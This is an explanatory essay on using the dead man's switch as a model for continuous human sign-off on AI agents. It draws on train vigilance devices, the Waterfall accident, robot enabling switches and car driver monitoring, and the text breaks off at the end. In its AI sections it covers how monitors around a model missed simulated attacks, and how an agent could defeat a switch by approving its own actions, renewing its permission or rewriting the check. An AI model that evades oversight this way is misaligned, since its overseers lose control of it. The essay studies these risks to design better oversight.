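# The dead man's switch as a model for continuous human sign-off on AI agents

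## What a dead man's switch does, and what it would mean for an AI agent

A dead man's switch is a control that stops a machine when the operator lets go of the control or stops responding. The name refers to an operator who dies at the controls, but the switch works equally well if the operator faints, falls or walks away. It spread with electric trams and underground trains in the early twentieth century, when a single driver replaced the two-person crew of a steam locomotive. Train drivers still hold down a pedal or handle of this kind, and boats, treadmills and chainsaws have similar switches.

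The dead man's switch most people have held is the bar on a lawn mower. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2015), a rule that dates from 1979, requires the user to stay in continuous contact with a control for the blade to keep turning. Once the user lets go, the blade must stop within three seconds. Restarting it must take a second, distinct action, so that a hand brushing the bar does not start the blade.

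### What silence means

A kill switch, such as the red button on a factory wall, stops a machine only when someone triggers it. If nobody notices a danger and presses the button, the machine keeps running. A dead man's switch stops the machine unless a person keeps signaling that it should run.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a benchmark paper on halting AI systems from outside, groups dead man's controls with emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. It defines them all by the immediate halt that follows activation. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves out who has to act, which matters a great deal for AI systems.

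A kill switch helps only if someone notices a problem and uses it. In tests described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each against the automated monitoring around Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. A person relying on this monitoring would have had no reason to use a kill switch during the attacks it missed.

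A dead man's switch works even if nobody notices a problem. In the September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports a proposal of this type from Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Each data-center chip would be built to stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The drawback is that harmless work also stops whenever the sender is late, ill or forgetful.

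### How an AI agent acts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in software or in the world. An action is one step the agent takes beyond writing text, such as running a command, sending an email or calling an online service.

The language model inside an agent cannot do any of these things by itself, because it only produces text. Some of that text is a request, in a fixed format, for a particular tool with particular inputs, and ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries it out. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the user's instructions to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool. After a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The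 cycle repeats, and control returns to the user only when the model replies without requesting a tool. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool requests before then.

In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. In five actions, Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. It then reports that the tests pass. If the developer has allowed the tools in advance, the user does nothing between typing the request and reading the report.

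### Where a stop can take hold

The most obvious place for a stop is just before an action runs, because the harness sits between the model's request and the action. In Anthropic's software, a developer can allow some tools, block others and leave the rest for a person to decide. They can also add a hook, a small program that runs before the tool and can reject the request. Rejecting an action does not by itself stop the agent, because the harness passes the rejection back to the model, which typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

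*Faramesh* (2026) is a design for a control layer that surrounds agents and can permit, deny or defer their actions. A deferred action waits for a person's decision, a timeout (the limit on how long a system waits without a confirming signal) or some other change in circumstances. If the person approves the action, the system records the approval and evaluates the action again under the same policy, so an approval cannot override a rule that forbids the action outright.

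An operator can also stop an agent between actions. In *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, the agent's code calls a checkpoint before it moves on to the next action. If the operator has paused the session, the code waits there. If the operator has stopped the session, the code halts with an error and the session cannot resume. One command halts every session at once. But the checkpoint is cooperative, meaning it works only where the agent's code calls it, and it does not interrupt a command already under way.

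Limits set in advance work without an operator. Anthropic lets developers cap both the number of passes through the cycle and the amount spent. In the example above, a cap of two passes would have ended the run before Claude edited anything. Spending can exceed its cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any subordinate agents spend before they stop, because the software can't count the cost of a response until it arrives.

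An operator can also act outside the cycle by taking away what the agent needs. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* lists revoking the agent's access to digital credentials and isolating it from the rest of an organization's systems. Agent Kill Switch, a product built by the Salesforce company MuleSoft, targets the resources agents depend on, according to Axios. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that unplugging a cable may be enough for a model on a company's own servers.

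*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* studies another kind of switch, which works through text the agent reads, such as a web page or the output of a tool. The text can halt the agent only if the model is disposed to accept outside correction, so this kind of switch is weaker than a check in the harness, which does not rely on the model's cooperation.

Most of these mechanisms are currently kill switches. To turn one into a dead man's switch, an engineer would have to reverse the default so that the harness checks for a valid confirmation from a person before each action and runs the action only if it finds one.

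### Three forms of continuous sign-off

Continuous sign-off is a rule that an AI agent may keep acting only while a person continues to confirm that it may, by being present, responding repeatedly or approving each action.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the main reason not to rely on permission given once, at the start. An agent plans, delegates work and keeps acting while its surroundings change, so the conditions that justified the permission may lapse partway through. A security control may fail, or the agent may meet a situation in which no one has evaluated it. Continuous sign-off ties the agent's authority to a person, whereas the paper ties it to evidence about these conditions and lets it shrink or recover as the evidence changes.

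In its simplest form, a dead man's switch requires a person to stay present. A person using a lawn mower, for example, does not approve each turn of the blade but must hold the bar to keep it turning. OpenAI's watch mode applies this idea to an agent that uses websites.

Another form is a permission that expires unless it is renewed, like the right to a metered parking space. Nitzberg's chip would work the same way, but with much less time between renewals. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers of AI agents to limit any standing permission to a specific command, type of input or resource. It says riskier operations should get no standing permission or should require confirmation again at a set interval. It also warns against approving all future operations of a given type, because this in effect removes human oversight of them.

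Renewal counts as sign-off only if a person does it. Engineers often use a heartbeat, a signal sent at regular intervals whose absence triggers a stop. A few lines of code can send that signal with nobody present, so it shows that a computer is running but not that anyone is watching the agent.

The strictest form is approval of each action. For example, a bank may ask a customer to confirm every payment on a phone, and it doesn't send the money if the customer ignores the message. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve commands in much the same way. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a guide for developers, shows how to build such a system. The model proposes an action, and if the software classifies it as risky, the program waits for a person. It cancels the action if the person refuses or the wait times out. Cancelling on a timeout makes the system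 similar to a dead man's switch, in which a lack of response also stops the machine.

Designers rarely require approval for every action. Temporal's example approves low-risk actions automatically. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lets an agent carry out low-risk and reversible operations alone but requires explicit confirmation for those that are high-risk, irreversible or commit someone to something in the real world. It also records who confirmed and what the confirmation covered. This sensibly reduces the number of approvals, but it means that continuous sign-off governs only some of the agent's actions, and the agent proceeds with the rest even if no human responds.

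The forms differ in how much an agent can do after one confirmation. Suppose an agent takes one action a second under a permission that lasts a minute. If its supervisor leaves just after renewing the permission, the agent can take about 60 more actions before it stops. If each action needed approval, the agent could take none, but a supervisor who stayed would have to answer 60 requests a minute. If the permission depended on the supervisor's presence, the number of further actions would fall somewhere in between, depending on how quickly the system detected that the person had gone.

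### Four assumptions behind the switch

A dead man's switch works on a machine only if four conditions hold. The cases below test these conditions on trains, robots, cars, trading systems and AI agents.

**On a mower, holding the switch is almost enough to show that the operator is fit to supervise.** The Commission's *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers*, its announcement of the rule, explains that the blade control addresses injuries that happen when the operator leaves the mowing position, and holding the bar shows roughly where the operator is standing. An operator can still be injured while holding the handle. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980) mentions a study of 36 foot injuries, in one of which the operator did so by putting a foot into the blade's path. Supervising an agent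 takes more than standing in the right place, because the person has to follow what the agent is doing and be able to judge it.

**Letting go takes effect before serious harm.** Every machine has a stop delay, the time between the order to stop and the moment its actions cease. Designers of metalworking presses build this into the layout. The operator must keep both hands on separate controls while the press closes, and the controls must be far enough away that a hand cannot reach the danger point in time. ISSA (2020), the International Social Security Association, gives the formula as

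S = (K × T) + C

where S is the minimum distance, K is the speed of a reaching hand (taken as 1,600 millimeters per second), T is the response time of the whole system and C is an additional margin. A press that takes half a second to stop needs its controls at least 800 millimeters from the danger, plus the margin. The Washington Administrative Code uses practically the same hand speed, 63 inches per second. A designer can therefore make a press safer either by stopping it faster or by moving the person farther away.

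A mower's handle is a fixed distance from the blade, so the argument over mowers was about how quickly the blade should stop. The industry proposed allowing it seven seconds; Consumers Union proposed three or four. Ramey and Persensky (1977), in *Power Lawn Mowers*, timed 100 people as they let go of a simulated mower handle and walked at a normal pace to touch points where a blade might be. The median time was 1.4 seconds for the nearest point and 2.2 for the farthest. They suggested 0.7 seconds as the conservative choice, because only about one person in twenty reached the nearest point faster than that.

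The Commission settled on a three-second limit for stopping the blade. Every participant's average time to the nearest point was shorter than that, with the slowest averaging 2.7 seconds. In court, the manufacturers argued that the evidence did not justify the limit, while a consumer advocate, John Hayward, argued that it was too slow. The experiment assumed the worst case, in which people go straight from the handle to the blade. The Commission expected its standard as a whole, including foot shields, to prevent or lessen about 60,000 of some 77,000 blade injuries a year. So a switch can be worth having even if a person could sometimes reach the blade before it stops, provided that most people do not go straight for it. For an agent, the corresponding measure is how much harm it can do during the stop delay.

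**Stopping is safe.** A stopped mower blade injures nobody who leaves it alone. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning that the stopped system does no further harm. Reaching it does not always require shutting down the whole machine. On some mowers the blade stops while the engine keeps running, so the user can empty the grass catcher without restarting. For an agent, the assumption would be that a task can be interrupted at any point without the half-finished work causing damage.

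**The machine cannot supply the signal itself**, just as a mower cannot grip its own bar. People can defeat a dead man's switch. Some boaters, for example, tie the engine cutoff cord to the boat instead of to themselves. Washington's rule for presses guards against tampering by requiring that only authorized persons can move the controls. In each case, though, the tampering is done by a person, not the machine. For an agent, the equivalent assumption would be that none of its actions can produce the confirmation, whether by pressing its own approval button, renewing its own permission or rewriting the program that checks. Anthropic's hooks run in the developer's application, outside the text that the model works with. That separation helps only as long as the agent's tools cannot reach the application.

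## The train driver's pedal and the robot operator's grip switch

On a train, the dead man's switch is usually a pedal on the cab floor or a spring-loaded handle on the power lever. Releasing it cuts power to the motors and applies the emergency brake. On the New York subway, such switches worked as intended at least three times, in 1927, 1940 and 2010.

A pedal works well when a sick driver falls off the seat or lifts a foot. It works less well when the driver slumps in place, because a leg resting on the pedal presses it much as a healthy driver would. Some railways therefore use a pedal that must be held in a middle position, so that pressing too hard stops the train just as letting go does. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reviewed the literature on such pedals while investigating an express train accident. It concluded that the weight of a lower leg can still sometimes hold the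 pedal at the right pressure, even when the driver is unconscious.

### Devices that demand a repeated response

Railways responded by adding vigilance devices, which require the driver to do something at intervals that a limp leg cannot do. The best-known example is the Sifa, used in Germany and several neighboring countries. The name is short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or "safety driving circuit." It usually works like this:

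1. The driver presses the pedal and holds it down.
2. Within 30 seconds, the driver briefly releases the pedal and presses it again, which restarts the timer.
3. If 30 seconds pass without a release, a warning light comes on in the cab.
4. If the driver still does not react, a warning sound follows for a few seconds.
5. After a further short wait, the emergency brake stops the train.

Rail Cargo Group's *Safety driving circuit or the dead man's handle*, a freight operator's description of its own locomotives, confirms the 30-second interval. The company's drivers can use a dashboard lever instead of the pedal.

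The Sifa catches a driver who has collapsed onto the pedal, but more slowly than a simple pedal catches one who has let go. If the driver collapses just after a release, the train runs for the full 30 seconds and then through the warnings before it begins to brake. At 100 km/h, it covers about 830 meters in those 30 seconds. One version of the Sifa counts distance as well as time, so a fast train cannot go as far between responses.

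A shorter interval would catch a collapse sooner, but drivers would have to respond more often. Even at 30 seconds, a driver must lift a foot at least 120 times an hour. A movement repeated that often becomes a habit, which a driver can keep up without paying attention. In East Germany, several serious accidents happened after drivers fell asleep and the pedal somehow kept receiving its signal. The state railway then introduced a version called Sifa 86. Drivers had to press a button whenever a light came on, and because it came on at random times and distances, they could not time their response by rhythm alone.

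Other vigilance devices require fewer responses because they restart the timer whenever the driver moves the power lever or the brake. They interrupt only a driver who has done nothing for a while. Engineers call these devices task-linked. This design seems better than a fixed rhythm because the evidence that the driver is working comes from driving the train.

Even a prompt response is weak evidence that a driver is paying attention. ATSB (2024) investigated an accident involving train 7MP5, whose driver was fatigued and not attending to the signals. The train's vigilance device did not detect this, which ATSB described as consistent with the known limits of such devices. A check of recent working hours might not have revealed the problem either, because the driver had been off duty for more than 17 hours before the shift. Cars that monitor a driver's hands and eyes also have difficulty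 detecting when someone is awake but not paying attention.

### The Waterfall accident

On January 31, 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve near Waterfall station in New South Wales (NSW), Australia. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. According to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*, the commission concluded that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had then held the dead man's pedal in position, so the emergency brake never came on.

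The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* examined the pedal on a Tangara, a type of train on which the driver could either press a pedal or twist a handle on the power lever. The pedal was the kind with a middle position. The system's parts worked correctly when investigators tested them after the accident. The fault was in the design, which let a heavy driver hold the pedal in place without trying.

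Part of the explanation is that the pedal took much less force to hold than to set. On this train and five others, investigators found that a driver needed 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal, but only 39 to 54 newtons to keep it from releasing. A resting leg can easily supply the holding force, which is roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kilogram object. The specification set no minimum for the release force. Routine maintenance would not have revealed the problem, because the engineer only pressed the pedal until an indicator light came on.

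The investigators also recruited three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight to act as incapacitated drivers in a simulator. They found a person weighing more than 110 kg, with both feet well forward, could hold the pedal in position with the weight of their legs alone. Someone of the driver's weight, about 118 kg, could do it with one foot and crossed legs. The twist handle sometimes stayed in position too, but the volunteers could not repeat this reliably.

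The ministry was slightly less certain than the commission about what had happened to the driver. The post-mortem found a blockage of up to 90 percent in one coronary artery, which made a cardiac event likely. But the driver had also just returned from five weeks' leave to a shift that began at 1:12 a.m., and the ministry thought brief lapses into sleep were possible. The pedal should have stopped the train in either case.

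### What the railway knew

The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the weakness for more than 14 years. In November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service, one of its instructors wrote in a memo that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring." He added that jamming his feet under a heater had the same effect. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem. In 1991 it accepted that leg weight alone could in theory hold the pedal, but only if the driver weighed more than 115 kg.

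Over the next 12 years, the authority accumulated risk assessments, letters and studies on the pedal, including proposals to add a vigilance device. The NSW Ministry of Transport found that the authority changed the system only once in that time, when it reversed the handle's twist direction for occupational health reasons. Railway Gazette reported McInerney's finding that the warnings had been "filed and forgotten." Managers had also dismissed an incident with a very similar pedal in the neighboring state of Victoria as something that could not happen in NSW. Five days after the Waterfall accident, a driver reported the trick with the heater, and the authority treated it as new in its papers.

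The manufacturer's solicitors argued that nobody can design a foot pedal without limitations, and that the authority's specification had not asked for one. That is a fair point about pedals in general, but it does not excuse the authority, whose other safety rules assumed that this pedal could not fail. Its medical standards for drivers, for example, relied on the pedal to stop the train if a driver collapsed. That reliance made careful heart checks seem less necessary, so the pedal's weakness was more dangerous than it looked.

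Some drivers had deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging the stick of a red signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks under the desks of all 29 cars they chose at random. In eight, someone had added a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. The ministry found no evidence that the Waterfall driver had wedged the pedal. Drivers had complained that the system was difficult to use and caused something like repetitive strain injury, so at least some had a reason to want relief.

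The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) uses "isolation" for switching off a safety system under an authorized procedure and "circumvention" for doing so without one. A railway needs a way to isolate the system, since otherwise a faulty pedal would strand a train. The flagstick left no record, so managers could not tell from the controls how many trains were running without a working dead man's switch.

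### The guard

The authority had counted on the guard as a further defense. He was a crew member at the back of the train and could apply the emergency brake from there, but he did not. According to the ministry, he realized the train was out of control only when it failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

Several things help explain why the guard was slow. Guards learned to be ready to stop the train in an emergency, but nobody trained them to recognize speeding or decide what to do about it. Speeding was also common on that stretch. Over about a week ending on the day of the accident, 77 of 209 trains averaged more than 69 km/h there, the highest average a four-car train could reach without breaking a limit. The guard knew the driver to be careful and was probably very tired himself. Some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers about anything.

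So the guard in effect held a kill switch. He had the authority and the means to stop the train, but he had about a minute to decide to do so and little chance of noticing in time that he should.

### Whether a vigilance device would have helped

The train left Waterfall at 7:12:51 and passed a signal near the accident site about 88 seconds later. The driver's last action was probably to apply full power, about 68 seconds before the train reached that signal. A vigilance device would have had to complete its cycle in that time and still leave time to brake.

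The NSW Ministry of Transport describes a typical cycle as a wait, a visual warning, an audible warning and then the brake, and notes that only task-linked devices adjusted to the train's speed could complete it in under 60 seconds. One of Sydney's other fleets had such a device, and a study for the commission concluded that the device would have prevented the accident. The train did not need to stop completely, because it entered the curve at about 117 km/h and investigators calculated that it might have stayed upright at up to 110 km/h. Even then, it might have derailed on the next curve. By the same arithmetic, a Sifa would probably have begun braking within about 40 seconds of the driver's last response, leaving nearly half a minute before the curve.

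The ministry still warned against fully replacing the pedal with a vigilance device, because on another stretch of track a train might reach a dangerous speed in less time than the device's shortest cycle. The ATSB had a similar doubt about busy city lines, where trains run close together and drivers have a heavy workload. A railway has good reason to want both devices, since a working pedal acts immediately when the driver lets go, while a vigilance device catches a driver who never lets go, but only after a delay.

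A stopped train is safe largely because signals keep other trains away from it, a protection that many other users of dead man's switches lack. When the wreck at Waterfall disturbed the electrical circuits on the opposite track, a signal there turned red and stopped an oncoming train, carrying about 800 passengers, about four kilometers away.

### What changed

After McInerney's interim report in January 2004, RailCorp, the authority's successor, dismissed two senior managers. According to Railway Gazette, the state's premier announced that the Tangara fleet would get vigilance devices within the year. The commission's final report in 2005 recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defenses against a driver's incapacitation.

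ONRSR's *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), from Australia's national rail safety regulator, lists that recommendation as implemented and verified. Sydney's passenger trains met it with some combination of a dead man's switch, a vigilance device and trainstops, which are trackside devices that apply the brakes if a train passes a red signal. One older fleet did not have two such defenses, so the guard rode in the cab beside the driver until new trains replaced the fleet.

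The safeguards need to be independent because a heavy leg that can hold down one pedal would also hold down a second pedal of the same design. The leg cannot press a button when a light comes on, and it has no effect on a trainstop.

The commission also wanted automatic train protection, equipment that slows or stops a train when it exceeds its permitted speed, but this took much longer to deliver. According to ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020), the Tangara fleet was due to have the equipment by June 2018, but by March 2020 the forecast had slipped to September 2022. Unlike the pedal and the vigilance device, automatic train protection does not need to detect the driver's condition, so it would respond to a speeding train whether the driver was dead, asleep or careless.

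### The three-position switch on a robot

Industrial robot arms normally work at full speed behind fences, with nobody inside. Sometimes a person has to go in, for example to teach the robot a new movement or to find out why it keeps dropping parts. That person carries a teach pendant, a hand-held control unit with an enabling switch built into the grip. The switch only permits movement, which the operator then commands with other buttons.

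The switch has three positions:

- **Released:** the robot stops.
- **Held halfway:** the robot may move.
- **Squeezed hard:** the robot stops.

The first two positions work like the bar on a lawn mower. The third is there because someone who sees the arm swing toward them, or who gets an electric shock, may clench their hand instead of letting go. With a two-position grip, clenching would keep the robot moving. After a hard squeeze, the operator has to release the switch fully before the robot can move again. Otherwise the robot could restart as the operator's hand relaxed and the switch passed back through the middle position.

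The Tangara pedal also had a middle position but failed anyway, mostly because drivers held it with a leg rather than a hand. Holding a spring-loaded grip halfway in takes continuous effort, and a limp hand tends to open. A seated driver's leg presses down on a pedal even without effort. A three-position switch therefore works only if an incapacitated operator is unlikely to hold it in the middle position. The designer has to test this with people of different sizes and postures before the switch enters service, whereas the Waterfall investigators could test the pedal only after the accident. Someone who wanted to defeat the grip could still do so with tape or a clamp.

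### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the international standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers robots installed in a workplace. ISO published the third edition of the first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), in February 2025. Earlier editions already required three-position switches on teach pendants.

According to a summary by IBF Solutions, which makes machinery safety software, the 2025 edition of the second part requires the enabling function to produce a protective stop, which ends the hazardous movements that the protective devices control. The standard lists the enabling function as conditional, so only some installations need it. Emergency stops, protective stops and reduced speed are mandatory.

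The summary also gives the reliability required of each function, graded in performance levels from *a* to *e*, with *e* the most demanding. By default, the emergency stop needs level *c* and the enabling function needs level *d*, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A designer can depart from these defaults only with a more thorough risk assessment.

The standard sets stricter requirements for the enabling switch, which is the dead man's switch, than for the emergency stop, or kill switch. This makes sense because the operator beside the arm relies on the enabling switch all the time, whereas the emergency stop is mainly a backup for when other protections have failed.

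According to the American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard also calls for an operating-mode selector that locks in each position, for example with a removable key, and allows only one mode at a time. The operator can take the key into the enclosure so that a colleague outside cannot switch the robot back to automatic operation. Access codes can serve the same purpose.

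A stop must also leave the arm in a safe state, because an arm that loses power and sags could crush the person beneath it. The design requirements listed in iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a summary of the standard, include the robot's ability to hold its position.

### Why the speed limit matters

In the manual reduced-speed mode, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimeters per second, according to the summary from IBF Solutions. The control system enforces this limit, so it does not depend on the operator's restraint. The standard also provides for a manual high-speed mode, in which the robot may move faster.

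The limit determines how far the arm can travel before a person manages to stop it. The distance is

d = (v × t) + v² / (2a)

where v is the arm's speed, t is the time before braking starts, including the operator's reaction, and a is the rate at which the arm slows down. If the operator takes half a second to notice a problem and let go, the first term is

250 mm/s × 0.5 s = 125 mm

which is a little more than the width of a hand. Braking adds to this. If the arm slows by 2,500 millimeters per second every second, it needs another 12.5 millimeters, for a total of about 138.

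At two meters per second, the same arm would travel one meter during the operator's half-second reaction and another 80 centimeters while braking. The speed is eight times as high, but the total distance is about 13 times as long, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

A low speed also makes the calculation less sensitive to errors in the assumed reaction time. Someone who is tired or looking at the pendant will probably take longer than half a second to react. Each extra tenth of a second adds 25 millimeters of travel at the reduced speed, compared with 200 at two meters per second.

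A designer can make a metalworking press safer by moving the operator farther away. When someone has to teach a robot at close range, the designer slows the robot instead.

A train driver's pedal does not include this second safeguard. It detects that the driver has gone or let go, and it applies the brake at whatever speed the train is traveling. That is reasonable for its purpose, since a driver who has collapsed can't react at any speed, but it relies on other people and equipment to keep the train at a safe speed. The curve at Waterfall had a limit of 60 km/h, and that morning keeping to it depended entirely on a trackside sign and a driver who was incapacitated.

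By contrast, the robot standard assumes an operator who is present, conscious and watching the arm, but who may still need half a second to notice a problem. The enabling switch lets the operator stop the arm, and the speed limit gives them time to do it. An AI agent that works through hundreds of actions in a row has no such limit unless its designer sets one.

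## Driver-assistance systems that check for hands and eyes

Many new cars can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead under a driver's supervision. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2, and examples include Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist. The driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to brake or steer at any moment, because the car may not warn them when it has missed something.

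Unlike a train driver or a robot operator, someone supervising a partly automated car may have nothing to do for long stretches, because the car usually drives without help. Supervising an AI agent can be similar, and cars are the best-studied example of how well people supervise such systems.

A carmaker needs to know whether the driver is present and paying attention. A driver is present if they are in the seat and physically able to act, and attentive if they are taking in the road and would notice a hazard in time. A sensor can detect presence fairly directly, but it can only infer attention from what the driver's hands and eyes are doing.

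### What a hand on the wheel shows

A torque sensor in the steering column measures how hard something is twisting the wheel. Even a relaxed hand usually pulls slightly to one side, so a small twist suggests that someone is holding on. If the sensor detects no twist for a while, the car prompts the driver to turn the wheel slightly.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how this worked in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a US research group that insurers fund.) First, a gray icon and a flashing blue light appeared, with a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could respond by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or rolling a dial. If the driver did nothing, stronger alerts followed. As a last resort, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop and locked the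 driver out of the feature for the rest of the trip.

This is a dead man's switch with a timer, much like the Sifa on a German train, and it makes errors in both directions. In a study of 14 people who drove the Model 3 for a month, about half of the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. A weight on the rim can prevent alerts when nobody is holding the wheel, because the torque sensor, like the pedal in the Waterfall accident, responds to force from any source. In 2018 the US road safety regulator ordered a company to stop selling Autopilot Buddy, a device made to prevent the alerts in this way.

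A nudge in reply to an alert is better evidence because it shows that someone is awake enough to respond, but it does not show where that person is looking.

### What a camera adds

A driver-monitoring camera usually sits near the steering wheel and lights the driver's face with infrared, so it works at night without dazzling the driver. Software finds the head and eyes in each image, estimates the direction of gaze and assigns it to a zone, such as the road ahead, a mirror or the center screen. A timer starts when the gaze leaves the road, and the car alerts the driver if they do not look back soon enough.

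A camera can catch a driver who nudges the wheel while reading a phone in their lap, but two crashes in early 2024 show its limits. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but cannot make rules, covers both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In each crash, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise hands-free hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked.

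In San Antonio, Texas, the driver kept looking at the car's infotainment system and only glanced at the road. Each glance could reset the alert timer, so a driver could look away for most of a minute, a few seconds at a time, without setting off an alert. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone. Ford's software could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in front of it, so a driver could use a phone held there without setting off an alert.

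The San Antonio problem can be fixed fairly simply by adding up glances over a longer period. The Philadelphia problem is harder because a camera estimates where a driver is looking but not what they are taking in. Even without a phone, a driver can look straight ahead and think about something else. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international rule on driver assistance, states that monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement."

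Many carmakers have not used even the available methods well. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 systems from nine manufacturers and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position and give several types of escalating alert.

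### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports the findings from 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

Many of the 956 crashes provide little evidence about Autopilot. In 165 of them another vehicle was at fault, in 81 Autopilot was not fully on or had no bearing on the crash, and 131 were indeterminate. The most important group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

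For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 meters in five seconds, so in more than half of these crashes the driver had a good chance to react. But in 82 percent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

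NHTSA also found that these drivers were meeting Autopilot's requirements for driver engagement when they crashed, yet they did not react to what was in front of them. This is strong evidence that the check measured the wrong thing. It can't show how many crashes the check prevented, because the investigators studied only drives that ended in a crash.

In another 111 crashes, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. Autopilot asked drivers for a light push on the wheel, but a harder push cancelled the steering. The investigators did not say how many of these drivers were answering an alert. Even so, the design is poor because the push that confirms supervision differs only in strength from the one that turns off half the system.

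### The recall and what followed

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, a little over two million vehicles. It accepted that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy, which Tesla delivered as software:

- an optional setting in which one pull of the lever turns on Autopilot, and overriding the steering turns off the cruise control as well
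- stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns on Autopilot
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has forced out of Autopilot three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera is available
- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y

An ordinary dead man's switch keeps no record of earlier releases, so an operator who lets go ten times a day can restart the machine ten times. A suspension penalizes repeated inattention, although a driver who always answers the alert in time may never receive one.

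NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. Its *EA22002 Close Resume* describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and links foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. On the same day, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

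By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, nine of them frontal. Its test center compared cars before and after the update, with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Both findings are concerning but inconclusive, because NHTSA did not yet have the mileage it needed to calculate a crash rate, and the test did not include cars with a working camera.

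NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, almost 99 percent, now have the update. Yet reported crashes rose from 135 in March to 236 in July 2026, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), which counts crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Four of the July crashes were fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on another three.

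These figures combine Autopilot with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a supervising driver. They are counts rather than rates, so some or all of the rise could come from people using the systems more. According to Lambert, Tesla also redacts its account of each fatal crash, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the driver was paying attention.

In a separate inquiry, NHTSA is examining whether Full Self-Driving fails to detect when glare, fog or something similar has degraded its view, and so fails to warn the driver. Even an attentive driver supervises less well without knowing that the system's view is impaired. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) explains that the agency upgraded the inquiry in March 2026 to cover 3.2 million cars, and that it must upgrade an inquiry before it can seek a recall.

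### Eighteen seconds under UN Regulation 171

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB calls the need for one urgent. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024 and applies in the European Union and elsewhere, sets time limits and requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes.

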